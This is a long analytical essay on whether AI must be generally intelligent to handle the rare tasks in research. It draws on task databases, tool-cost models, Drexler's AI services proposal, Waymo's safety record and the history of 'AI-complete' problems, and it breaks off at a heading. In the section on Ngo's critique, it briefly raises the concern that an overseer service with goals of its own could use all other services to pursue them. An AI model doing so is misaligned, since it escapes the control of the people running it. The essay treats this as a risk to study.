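Economists who study automation often start from O\*NET, an American database that lists the tasks in about 1,000 occupations. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Epoch AI judged that six of the database's 14 tasks for medical scientists need only abstract reasoning, meaning work with language, logic or mathematics. These six are standardising drug doses, teaching, writing papers, writing grant applications, advising doctors, and helping to set health standards. The other eight include preparing tissue samples, using electron microscopes and planning studies. Only one of the six is among the five most important tasks.

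Epoch concludes that an AI able to do the whole job would also have to handle equipment, coordinate with colleagues and keep a complex project going for a long time. It argues that by the time AI could do all this, it would already have taken over a large share of ordinary jobs.

The labels are Epoch's guesses, and they are strict. Planning a study fails the test, even though much of planning is reasoning. AI has also become much better at using computers and working for hours at a time since Epoch made the list. It has made less progress on the physical tasks, but a general intelligence without a body couldn't do those either. So the list is good evidence that research takes many kinds of ability, but weak evidence that a single system must have them all.

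A list of 14 entries also hides most of the rare tasks. One entry covers all research into new medical methods and instruments. The O\*NET list closest to AI research is just as vague, so Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a replacement with more than 60 tasks. The number of tasks in a job depends on how finely it is divided. Epoch split a task wherever AI seemed likely to automate its parts at very different times, then rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI works with little or no human involvement.

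Epoch's tasks fall into six groups: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. OpenAI used these groups to classify what its researchers do with coding agents. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the agents did more of every kind of work in August than in January, but high-level planning still made up very little of their output. Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully needed at least one human intervention.

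EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports figures that OpenAI published in November. In October, agents finished an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Success also varied with the type of work. From August to mid-October, the rate was 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

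OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the rise since March may not be due only to better agents. The rates also exclude tasks that nobody tried to delegate. The gap between 79% and 25% is still informative, because these are some of the broadest AI systems and they were working for the company that makes them. A general system can also have a long tail of tasks that it can attempt but does badly.

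### A model of the tail

Suppose a field's work consists of 10,000 types of task, and their frequencies follow *Zipf's law*, a pattern best known from the frequencies of words. The second most common type comes up half as often as the most common, the third comes up a third as often, and so on. If people build tools for the *n* most common types, the tools cover this share of the work:

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10,000).

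The sum in the denominator is about 9.79. For 100 tools, the sum in the numerator is 5.19, so they cover 53% of the work. A thousand tools cover 76%. Covering the other 24% takes 9,000 more tools, and the rarest type of task comes up only about once in 98,000 tasks.

This example is only an illustration, because nobody has counted the types of task in a science. The result also depends heavily on how quickly the frequencies fall. The 100 tools would cover only 9% of the work if a task's frequency were inversely proportional to the square root of its rank, but 93% if it were inversely proportional to the rank to the power of 1.5. The example also weights tasks only by how often they come up, though a rare task may matter far more than a common one.

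Even under Zipf's law, a hundred excellent tools might be enough to transform a field if people did the remaining tasks. The 53% that the tools would cover happens to be the share of human tasks that machines had to take over for a tenfold gain in Jones's main example, though the uncovered tasks would limit any further gain.

Rare tasks may also be unusual combinations of common steps. A scientist who studies an obscure virus might need to search a database, line up some genetic sequences and run a statistical test, all of which are routine. There are nearly a billion ways to use three different tools in order from a set of a thousand, so a good set could cover far more types of task than it has tools. Combining tools reduces the number that people have to build, but it makes choosing among them harder, because somebody has to know which ones to combine and how.

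People can also change the work. *On Jaggedness*, an essay about the uneven abilities of AI, points out that jobs took their present form before AI existed, and that employers may now have a strong incentive to make them less messy and easier to split into parts. Laboratories did something similar when they adopted a standard plastic plate with 96 wells, which lets one robot handle samples for thousands of different tests. But such redesign is most worthwhile for work that recurs, so it will reduce the number of rare tasks without eliminating them.

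### The fixed cost of a tool

Developers have to spend money on collecting data and on building and testing a tool before anyone can use it. If that costs *F* and each use saves *v*, people have to use the tool more than *F*/*v* times to save money overall.

Suppose the field with 10,000 types of task performs a million tasks a year. The most common type then comes up about 102,000 times a year, and the rarest about 10 times. If a tool lasts five years and saves $100 per use, the number worth building depends on what each one costs to make:

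| Cost of making one tool | Types of task worth a tool | Share of the work covered |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 51 | 46% |
| $100,000 | 510 | 70% |
| $10,000 | about 5,100 | 93% |
| $5,000 | all 10,000 | 100% |

Each tenfold fall in the cost between $1 million and $10,000 adds about 23 percentage points. Half of a field's work could therefore lack tools even if AI could do all of it.

Maja Svanberg and colleagues studied this problem for computer vision in *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024). In one example, a small bakery has five bakers who earn $48,000 each and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. A camera system to do the checking would save about $14,000 a year, much less than it would cost to develop and run. Across the American economy, they estimated that businesses would find it worthwhile to automate only 23% of the vision work that AI could do, measured by wages.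 The share would rise if one company built a system and sold it to thousands of bakeries.

Those estimates are out of date because they assume that a business has to pay for a vision system trained on its own examples. A general model can now do many such checks from a photograph and a written instruction. The study is still good evidence that fixed costs can prevent automation that is technically possible.

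*NatureBench* (2026) gives some idea of how much easier it has become to make a specialised scientific tool. Its 90 tasks come from papers in ten of *Nature*'s sister journals. Each paper claimed the best result so far on a computational problem. Coding agents received the data and a task description, and had to develop their own method without seeing the published one or searching the web. The best agent, running Claude Opus 4.7, matched the published result on 47.8% of the tasks and beat it by a clear margin on 17.8%. The agents succeeded mostly by turning the scientific problem into a familiar kind of prediction problem, and their most common mistake was choosing the wrong method.

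So an agent can often replace a specialised method that a research team had to invent. But these tasks are unusually tidy, because the benchmark's developers started with about 5,500 papers and kept only those with public data and an answer that a computer could score. Many rare tasks have neither. The models may also have learned about some of the published methods during training.

### Drexler's services

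If AI can build tools cheaply, people don't have to build one for every rare task in advance. This idea is central to Drexler's 2019 proposal for *comprehensive AI services*. He pictures all possible tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together. Each service covers part of the space, like a tile on a floor, and broader services are larger tiles. Gaps between the tiles are tasks that no service can do yet.

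When a new task arrives, the system would deal with it roughly like this:

1. It turns a description of the task into a list of numbers that gives the task's position in the space. The description might include the subject, the kind of output and how quickly the user needs it.
2. It looks for services close to that position and passes the task to one or more of them.
3. If none is close enough, another service fills the gap, by adapting an existing service or training a new one.
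4. If that fails too, broader and slower services do research on new designs, training methods and data.

Finding an existing service close to the one needed is easy. Drexler cites a method that could pick out 100 close matches from more than 10 million candidates within milliseconds, and that the online retailer Alibaba already used to recommend products. Developing a new service when none fits takes more work, but only the first time, since the service remains available afterwards.

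Drexler also thinks that specialisation is efficient in itself. Organic chemistry and financial management have little in common, so separate systems can learn them at the same time, as separate people do. He cites a 2017 translation program in which one component sent pieces of sentences to a few of its thousands of small networks. The networks came to specialise in different aspects of language during training, though nobody had assigned them different jobs.

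Drexler's proposal directly answers the argument from rare tasks, because it covers unfamiliar work without any single agent that can do everything. But he writes that a broad, integrated set of services that can keep extending itself "in itself constitutes general artificial intelligence". He denies only that general intelligence has to take the form of one agent. His proposal therefore supports the view that the benefits don't require a powerful autonomous agent more than it supports the view that narrow tools alone can provide them.

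### Who breaks down the task

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2019) agreed with Drexler that AI services would probably be able to replace people at most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. Many of the benefits of AI could therefore arrive before such a system. Ngo's main doubt was whether a set of services could compete with a unified system.

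He argued that many complex tasks don't split neatly into parts, and gave writing his comments as an example. He had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which drew on conversations, essays and a wide range of other knowledge, and which changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote about them. Language models have since made this example less of a problem for Drexler, because one model can do both and stop when the essay is finished. But that model is a broad system doing a bounded task, rather than two narrow systems working together.

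Even when a task can be split, someone has to design the parts and the connections between them, and Ngo doubted that people understand thinking well enough to do that. He pointed out that AI systems trained on a whole task at once were already outperforming systems assembled from hand-designed parts. But if developers let the parts and connections develop during training, nobody may know what each part does, and Drexler's services are supposed to have known, limited jobs.

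Ngo also thought that combining services for unfamiliar tasks would require a broad understanding of the world. An overseer that did this would need to plan and monitor long projects, and if it had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them. The system would then have a general and possibly dangerous agent at its centre. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services too, in which case their disagreement is about how well such an overseer would perform.

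People can divide a recurring task among tools in advance and build a pipeline, but for a rare task they have to work out the division each time or leave it to a broad model that plans the work and calls on tools. In an article for Anthropic, Laura Luebbert (2026) describes a test of the broad-model approach in virology. She and her colleagues asked several broad AI agents to retrieve sets of viral genetic sequences from a public database. The 120 requests resembled ones that virologists make when they track outbreaks or design diagnostic tests. Average accuracy ranged from 16.9% to 91.3%, depending on the agent.

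Even the same agent could give very different answers to the same request. The researchers asked an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 three times for a set of 266 Ebola sequences, and it returned 106, then 15, then 5. When they used one of these sets to estimate when the 2014 outbreak began, they got 1922.

They then gave the agents gget virus, a program that follows fixed rules and only retrieves viral sequences. Every agent's accuracy rose above 90%, and the best reached 99.7%. The general model interpreted the request, and the narrow tool retrieved the sequences reliably. With the tool, the choice of model mattered much less, so a weaker general model could do about as well as a stronger one on this task.

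Luebbert expects that future models may soon manage without such a tool, but thinks having an agent work out the retrieval from scratch every time would still be slow, expensive and hard to audit. The result favours building more narrow tools even if general AI arrives. But each one can take a lot of work to build. Luebbert's team had to collaborate with researchers at the organisation that runs the database, and the finished tool does one job.

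### One broad model or thousands of narrow ones

Ngo also objected that people use many of the same mental abilities for most of what they do, and that if AI services need those abilities too, it should be cheaper to build them once. Events since then have largely supported this objection. Developers now spend heavily on a *foundation model*, a large model trained on broad data, and then adapt it to many tasks. OpenAI's GPT-2 drew wide attention to this approach shortly after Drexler's report came out in January 2019.

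Suppose a tool built from scratch costs *F*, a foundation model costs *G*, and adapting the model to one task costs *a*. Building *n* separate tools costs *nF*, and the other route costs *G* + *na*, so the foundation model is cheaper when

*n* > *G* / (*F* − *a*).

If the foundation model costs $1 billion, adapting it costs $10,000 per task, and building separate tools costs $1 million per task, the foundation model is cheaper for more than about 1,010 tasks. For 10,000 tasks, it cuts the total cost from $10 billion to $1.1 billion.

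The field in the earlier example could not pay for the foundation model on its own, since tools for all its work would save only $500 million over five years. But once other fields and industries have paid for it, the field needs to pay only for adaptations. At $10,000 each, adaptations are worth making for 93% of its work, compared with 46% for separate tools. Often an adaptation is just a written instruction, which costs almost nothing.

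This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to cover the long tail with narrow tools alone. If governments banned broad models, each rare task would again have to justify the full cost of its own tool, and most would never get one. This is less of a problem for Aguirre's proposal, which allows general-purpose systems at about the level of an average person. His plan depends on how capable a broad model must be to make and adapt tools well. The agents in *NatureBench* were good enough to do so for many tidy problems while falling well short of top experts at everything, but they were probably better than an average person at this kind of work.

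A large model costs more to run than a small one, so for a task that comes up millions of times a day it can be worth training a small specialised model, often with the large one's help. Tools such as AlphaFold also learn from specialised data that a general model may not have used well, and they can cost very little to train. So the cheapest arrangement is probably narrow tools for common tasks and a broad model for rare ones. However, tools adapted from the same foundation model may share its faults, which makes them less useful for checking each other.

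Drexler's proposal is compatible with much of this. He argued in his report that limiting a system's task doesn't require limiting its knowledge. In recent essays he still describes AI as a resource that people can organise for particular jobs, rather than as a population of minds with their own purposes. A foundation model that does one assigned job and stops fits that description, but its breadth comes from one expensive round of general training, not from combining thousands of systems that each learned a single task.

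### Patchwork general intelligence

A group of systems could also become generally intelligent without anyone planning it. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind call this "patchwork AGI". No single agent is generally intelligent, but the agents have complementary skills and can pass work to one another. To analyse a company, for example, one agent might plan the work, another find the company's financial reports, a third extract the figures and a fourth write code to look for trends.

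Tomašev and colleagues think general intelligence might appear in this form first, partly because using the most powerful model for every small job is wasteful. They want safety researchers to study networks of agents as well as individual agents.

Such a network counts as general intelligence if it behaves as one system and can handle unfamiliar tasks. One could test this by removing the people who run it and giving it a task nobody had prepared it for. The network would be a general intelligence, whatever its parts were like, if it found or built what it needed. If it needed somebody to choose or build another tool, its generality had come from people.

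Drexler's services would pass this test if they worked as he describes, but von Wendt's network of narrow AIs would fail it as long as it depended on people to fill its gaps. Today's agents are somewhere in between. OpenAI's agents finished, without help, about a third of the tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and people had chosen which tasks to give them.

If every assembly of tools that covers rare tasks by itself counts as general intelligence, then covering them without people requires general intelligence by definition. This claim is much weaker than it sounds, because it leaves open whether the system has to be a single agent and whether people could cover the rare tasks instead. Treating the assembly as a whole also matters for regulation, because a network could have the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence that Aguirre wants to prevent even if none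 of its parts did. A regulator that inspected each part separately could miss it.

### Whether human intelligence is a collection of skills

Daniel Kilov argues in *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) that human intelligence is largely a collection of narrow skills. He is answering David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, who argued in 2025 that intelligence means doing "more with less", as when physicists use one idea, the inverse square law, to understand gravity, electric forces and sound. In their view, a vast collection of specialised calculators would not be intelligent, however much it could do.

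Kilov collects evidence that experts rarely work like those physicists:

- Radiologists were no better than other people at finding the hidden character in *Where's Waldo?* pictures.
- Neurologists did badly when they had to diagnose heart problems.
- The better people were at bridge, the more trouble they had adapting to arbitrary changes in the rules.
- Garry Kasparov beat one opponent 4–0 at ordinary chess, but only drew 3–3 with him a month later when both could use computers.

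People also have trouble applying an idea from one subject to another. In 1980 Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked volunteers how doctors could destroy a tumour with radiation without harming the healthy tissue around it. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some volunteers had first read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads at once. In one experiment, only 3 of 15 people who had read the story solved the problem without a hint that the story was relevant. When the researchers told people to use the story, 76% of them in one experiment solved the problem at least partly, and everyone in another solved it.

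Kilov concludes that experts seem flexible mainly because they have already seen many different cases. He argues that if this counts as intelligence in people, then millions of specialised AI modules should count as general intelligence too. He calls such a system an "archipelago of experts".

Kilov makes a similar argument about discovery. When thousands of scientists look for unifying ideas, a few will succeed several times by luck, just as some people will get at least 15 heads if 10,000 people each toss a coin 20 times. Kilov says about ten people would, but the correct figure is about 200, which helps his case. If he is right, Amodei can't infer much about the value of intelligence from the fact that the same few people often make several major discoveries.

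But luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Kilov cites a 2016 study by Roberta Sinatra and colleagues, which found that scientists' most influential papers come at random points in their careers. That is evidence about timing within a career, but the same study found lasting differences between scientists in the impact of their work.

The experiments on experts show that skill in one area seldom carries over to another, but not that people lack a general ability to learn, which also matters for rare tasks. A neurologist can retrain as a cardiologist, and a new laboratory member picks up dozens of minor jobs without formal lessons. Drexler similarly distinguishes being competent at a task from being able to learn it.

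People handle many rare tasks by learning or improvising when the tasks come up. Drexler's services would similarly build a new service when one was needed. A fixed set of bounded tools, however large, would have to leave every task it didn't cover to people or to a system that could learn.

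## Self-driving cars as a test of the rare-case argument

Driving also has a long tail of rare cases, and engineers have worked on it for decades. Most of any trip is routine, but a car can always meet something its developers didn't plan for. Ed Olson, who runs the self-driving company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew (2026) the example of a pedestrian carrying a disco ball. Some people argue that safe driving needs general intelligence because roads keep producing new situations. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in more than a dozen American cities, so we can compare that argument with their record.

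### What people predicted

In July 2020 Elon Musk said that Tesla was "very close" to *level 5* autonomy, meaning the car can drive itself anywhere a person could. According to Gizmodo, he saw no fundamental challenges left, only many small problems and a long tail. A year later he was less confident. Information Age quotes his tweet that self-driving "requires solving a large part of real-world AI".

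The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued more carefully in a 2019 post, *AGI Has Been Delayed*, that a self-driving car doesn't need human-level general intelligence, but that anything with such intelligence could drive. He concluded that AGI should take at least as long as self-driving cars. Chris Urmson, the former leader of Google's self-driving project, expected those cars to spread over 30 to 50 years. When a reader commented that full autonomy would need an almost complete AGI, Brooks replied that he was not so sure.

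kraemahz (2022), in *Is full self-driving an AGI-complete problem?*, put the question to the forum LessWrong. "AGI-complete", or more often *AI-complete*, describes a task that nobody could solve without solving general intelligence as a whole. The post listed hazards such as sinkholes and thieves who pose as road workers. One reader answered that a car only has to make the kind of decision people make in a few seconds. Another doubted that people handle such situations especially well either.

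The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was more pessimistic. In *Rethinking “driverless cars”* (2023), he predicted that within a few years people would probably see the whole industry as an "epic fail", defeated by unusual cases and by AI that couldn't reason well enough. In *Common Sense Is All You Need* (2025), Latapie still argued that true autonomy requires common sense and that current AI lacks it.

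Nobody has built a level 5 car, so the claim that one would need general intelligence remains untested. The record so far covers the less ambitious task of driving without a person in the car on roads the company has chosen.

### Why rare cases are hard to test

Deaths are so rare per mile that a company can't easily show its cars cause fewer of them. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), worked out how far a fleet would have to go. Americans die in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, so the chance of a death in any one mile is about 0.0000000109. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would complete *n* miles without a death with probability

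(1 − 0.0000000109)^*n*.

To be 95% confident that a fleet is at least as safe as people, testers need this probability to be no more than 5%. That gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. If the fleet's death rate were about the same as the human rate, estimating it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Developers also keep changing the software, and miles driven by an old version are weaker evidence about a new one.

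Finding the faults may be as hard as measuring them. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, imagined a car that meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles, and asked how much a billion miles of testing would improve it. The answer depends on how many kinds of surprise there are:

- With 100 kinds, each occurring once in 100 million miles, the test reveals every kind about ten times. With luck, engineers fix them all.
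- With 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles, the test reveals only about 1% of them. Fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

With 100,000 kinds of surprise, engineers would have to test for about 69 billion miles to find half of them. Koopman calls this kind of long tail a *heavy tail*. It is harder to deal with than the tail in the Zipf example because there are no common surprises left to fix first. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a post on Koopman's blog, concludes that test-driving a car and fixing each failure may never make it safe enough, and that cars also need a way to detect when they have met a surprise.

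Nobody knows how heavy the tail of rare situations on real roads is, but it is probably heavier than a list of strange objects suggests. Koopman points out in a later essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, that familiar things can combine in unfamiliar ways. For example, a car should stop at a stop sign on a fixed pole and then go, but if a construction worker is holding the pole, it should wait until the worker turns the sign round.

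### Waymo's safety record

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project in 2009, has by far the most evidence. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same places:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
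|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Any airbag deployed | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Waymo's figures come from reports it must file with the federal government, and the figures for human drivers come from police reports and local traffic data. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the injury figure for human drivers, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes never reach the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%, so the result doesn't depend on it.

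The human benchmark matters more. Waymo's own injury rate varies little between cities, from 0.52 to 0.86, but the benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Even if people everywhere drove as safely as in Phoenix, Waymo's overall rate would still be about 66% lower than the human rate.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety supports the general result. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. In Austin, Waymo did worse than human drivers, but its service there opened to the public only in 2025, so that figure probably rests on few miles.

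The evidence has gaps. Quartz (2026) reports criticism that Waymo drives only on city roads it has already mapped, and that the worst crashes are too rare to compare. Waymo has now driven close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their figure assumes no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. Waymo wasn't to blame, but the comparison includes crashes regardless of fault, for both Waymo and human drivers. The human benchmark also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, and a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. Crash data also exclude other kinds of harm. In March 2026 a Waymo reportedly blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin.

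None of this is likely to account for a reduction of around 80% in injuries. kraemahz had asked whether better driving in normal traffic could make up for worse driving in extreme situations, and in Waymo's cities it has more than done so. At intersections, for example, Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers.

Koopman's heavy tail is compatible with this result. In his example, testing barely improves a car that meets a dangerous surprise every million miles. But human drivers in Waymo's cities have an injury crash about every 265,000 miles, so the car would injure people less often than they do even if every surprise injured someone. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman argues that lower average harm is only the starting point for judging safety. That seems right, since few people would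 accept a car that was safer on average but drove past stopped school buses.

### What the cars got wrong

On 5 November 2026, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In another incident, on Highway 280, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the state barred Waymo from freeways from 11 November because of "recurring incursions" into construction zones. Waymo said the Highway 101 incident involved no collisions or injuries, and it paused freeway trips in its other markets too. According to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the California ban was the company's second freeway halt in the state that year.

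The cars probably detected the cones and the police vehicles. What they apparently missed was what these meant, that the road was closed and that nobody should overtake. Earlier failures were similar:

- In December 2023 two Waymos in Phoenix, minutes apart, hit the same pickup truck. A tow truck was pulling it backwards at an angle, and the software wrongly predicted where it would go. Waymo recalled the software, which in practice meant sending every car an update.
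- In December 2025 Waymo issued another recall after its cars illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta. Koopman cites a school district's attempt to help train the cars to stop, which didn't work.
- In October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a car run by Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then treated the crash as a side impact and pulled over, dragging her about 6 metres. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis a year later.

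A person would rarely make any of these mistakes, which is the best evidence for the view that rare cases require a broad understanding of the world. The mistakes also show a danger that human drivers don't pose. Every car in a fleet runs the same software, so one fault can cause the same crash twice in a few minutes.

### How companies handle the tail

Robotaxi companies have made the driving task easier for their cars instead of waiting for software that can handle everything. Waymo maps an area in detail before its cars work there, and tests them in stages. Before it paused all US freeway driving, Waymo allowed its cars on freeways in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The cities in its safety data get hardly any snow, so its cars there have rarely had to drive in it.

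A car that can't handle a situation can also stop. Brooks predicted in 2019 that early services would depend on this, and said they would not truly replace human drivers. Stopping works well on a quiet street but is more dangerous on a freeway, where a stationary car is a hazard. The Cruise crash shows that even pulling over can be the wrong choice.

Once a car has stopped or slowed down, it can signal a person for help. Waymo's remote staff look through the car's cameras and answer questions or suggest a route, while the software keeps control of the steering and brakes. In February 2026 Waymo told a US senator that about 70 of these assistants were on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If every car were in use, each could have about 84 seconds of an assistant's time per hour. The ratio excludes staff who go to stuck cars and staff who clean and charge the fleet.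 Cruise needed far more people, and Marcus noted that in 2023 it had more support staff than cars.

Kyle Vogt, who then ran Cruise, told The National (2022) that he saw no reason ever to get rid of remote helpers. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, thinks remote helpers make the cars look more independent than they are. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said "we haven't actually removed the person", only moved them out of sight, though he admitted he didn't know the details of Waymo's system.

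Koopman calls remote assistants the "unlikely hero" of the industry because they supply the common sense that software lacks. But he lists four conditions for relying on them. The car must recognise that it needs help, the assistant must understand the scene, there must be enough time and control to fix the problem, and the assistant must get it right. Time is a serious limit on freeways. A car at 65 miles per hour travels about 290 metres in ten seconds, and Koopman thinks an assistant may need tens of seconds just to understand a complicated scene.

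Staff can also fall behind when many cars need help at once. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's software could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but so many cars sent requests for staff to confirm this that the requests piled up and cars blocked the streets.

Waymo has also made its software more general. In late 2025 it described a foundation model behind its driving system, part of which was trained with Google's general model Gemini to interpret rare scenes such as a burning vehicle. The cars run smaller models that learn from the large one. In 2026 Waymo announced a simulator, built on another of Google's broad models, that can generate events its cars have almost never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. Patel suggested to Karpathy that such models now provide much of the common sense that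 self-driving developers once had to build. Karpathy only partly agreed, since the models still make many mistakes.

This trend partly supports the rare-case argument, because developers found breadth useful, but a model that interprets road scenes is still far from general intelligence. Waymo has cut injuries substantially with a bounded system, which is good evidence that safe driving doesn't require artificial general intelligence, at least in mapped cities with mild weather. The fleet still relies on the general intelligence of its human assistants, but it needs only a small amount, provided the company limits where the cars go.

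The result also took a long time. Karpathy had a faultless ride in a Waymo test car in about 2014. He attributes the delay since then to a "march of nines", in which reaching 90% reliability, then 99%, then 99.9% each takes the same amount of work. Koopman says the industry has spent tens of billions of dollars. Waymo estimates that its cars have prevented 841 injury crashes. That is a large benefit per mile, but all their driving to June 2026 is less than a ten-thousandth of what Americans drive in a year. The benefit would become transformative only if the cars drove on far more roads, which would expose them to more rare situations.

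### How far research resembles driving

Most research can tolerate more errors than driving can. A laboratory robot that gets a strange reading can usually stop until someone checks it in the morning. Many mistakes also do little harm. *What's Hard About Long Tails?* argues that when a large share of problems are rare and unlike one another, fixing them one by one never brings the failure rate close to zero. A robotaxi company has to worry about that, but a chemist can use a tool that is wrong half the time if its suggestions are quick to check. Research therefore needs fewer of Karpathy's nines, except where an error could hurt someone, as in choosing doses for a clinical trial.

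Research is much harder to support with remote staff. Waymo's assistants need roughly the knowledge of an ordinary driver and can often answer in seconds, whereas a research tool may need a specialist for days. If each tool needs help once every 40 hours, one expert can support about 40 tools when each request takes an hour, but only one when each request takes a 40-hour week. The burden of knowledge makes support even harder for questions that cross several fields.

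Limiting where AI operates is also a bigger problem for science than for taxis. A taxi company can refuse to drive in snow and still serve most of its customers, but a research programme that stayed within well-understood areas would miss many of the discoveries people want from it. A driver mostly needs to get past a rare event safely, whereas in a laboratory that event may be the most valuable result of the year. A tool that paused and called a scientist could preserve that value, as long as it recognised that the result was unusual. The Waymos that entered the closure on Highway 101 may have failed to recognise that their situation was unusual.

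Success is also easier to measure in driving than in science. Waymo can count crashes per mile and compare them with a human benchmark, while scientists may disagree for years about whether a result matters. The scientific work most like city driving is therefore routine laboratory work with a clear measure of success, such as screening compounds or testing whether proteins bind. A laboratory could plausibly run many narrow tools for this work with a few people on call. Choosing a new direction for a field lacks the repetition and clear measure of success that made robotaxis possible, so their success is weak evidence on whether narrow tools could do it.

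## Tasks once said to need general intelligence

People once thought that many tasks besides driving would need general intelligence, including playing chess and Go, translating, working out what a pronoun refers to, and proving important new theorems. Computers now do all of these well, so we can check what kind of system each one required.

### AI-completeness

The label *AI-complete* for such tasks is modelled on *NP-complete*, a term from the theory of computation. A problem belongs to the class NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, even if finding one seems to take far longer. Drawing up a school timetable without clashes is an example. A problem in NP is *NP-complete* if a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every other problem in NP. Mathematicians prove this with a *reduction*, a fast procedure that turns any case of one problem into a case of another.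 Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains that reductions have shown thousands of problems from physics, biology and industry to be equivalent in this sense, so either all of them have fast solutions or none does.

Fanya Montalvo coined "AI-complete" in the 1980s. Erik Mueller used it in a 1987 dissertation on daydreaming, where he wrote that solving any one AI problem would solve all the others. In *Thinking About Foreign Policy* (1988), Mallery applied the term to understanding written text and defined AI-complete problems as being as hard as "making computers as intelligent as people".

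The narrow programs of the 1980s made it plausible that some tasks needed general intelligence. Mallery describes expert systems, which contained hundreds or thousands of rules about one small subject and failed suddenly on anything their programmers hadn't anticipated. In both 1991 and 2003, the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, gave vision and natural language as examples of *AI-complete* problems. According to the entry, every attempt to solve them had failed because they seemed to need so much context and "intelligence", even though they looked like separate problems.

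Shapiro argues in his encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* that several tasks need general intelligence. For example, understanding language takes encyclopedic knowledge, so a complete language system would also be a complete intelligent system. He includes vision too, if "interpreting" an image is defined broadly enough. That condition matters because almost any task needs general intelligence if it includes every case a person could handle, but a useful tool can leave many of those cases out.

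Nobody has proved a reduction between two practical tasks of this kind. A proof would need an exact account of the possible inputs and the correct outputs, and nobody has one for "understanding English". In 2003 Luis von Ahn and colleagues defined a hard AI problem partly by whether AI researchers agreed it was hard, which makes hardness a matter of current opinion. They wanted such problems for CAPTCHAs, the tests websites use to keep out automated programs. By 2014 a Google image-reading network could solve the hardest distorted-text CAPTCHAs 99.8% of the time.

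*Towards a theory of AI completeness* (Shahaf and Amir, 2007) added a person to the standard mathematical model of a computer. *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (Yampolskiy, 2012) built on this with a "human oracle", a function that can answer anything that at least one person could answer. It defines a problem as AI-complete if the oracle can solve it and a fast procedure can convert every other problem the oracle can solve into it.

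Yampolskiy then argues that the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, is AI-complete, because a judge can put any problem to the machine as a question. But this works only because the test, by allowing every question, already contains all the other tasks. A machine could also pass by imitating an ordinary person, who couldn't answer most of the questions the oracle can.

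Aaronson also points out that a reduction has to be weaker than the problems it connects. Otherwise a doctor could "reduce" diagnosis to chess by diagnosing the patient first, then setting up a position in which the best move stands for "influenza". Chess would then count as AI-complete, even though the doctor had already made the diagnosis.

Computers mastered these tasks decades apart, using very different methods. If the tasks were equivalent, solving one should have quickly led to solutions for the rest.

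### Chess and Go

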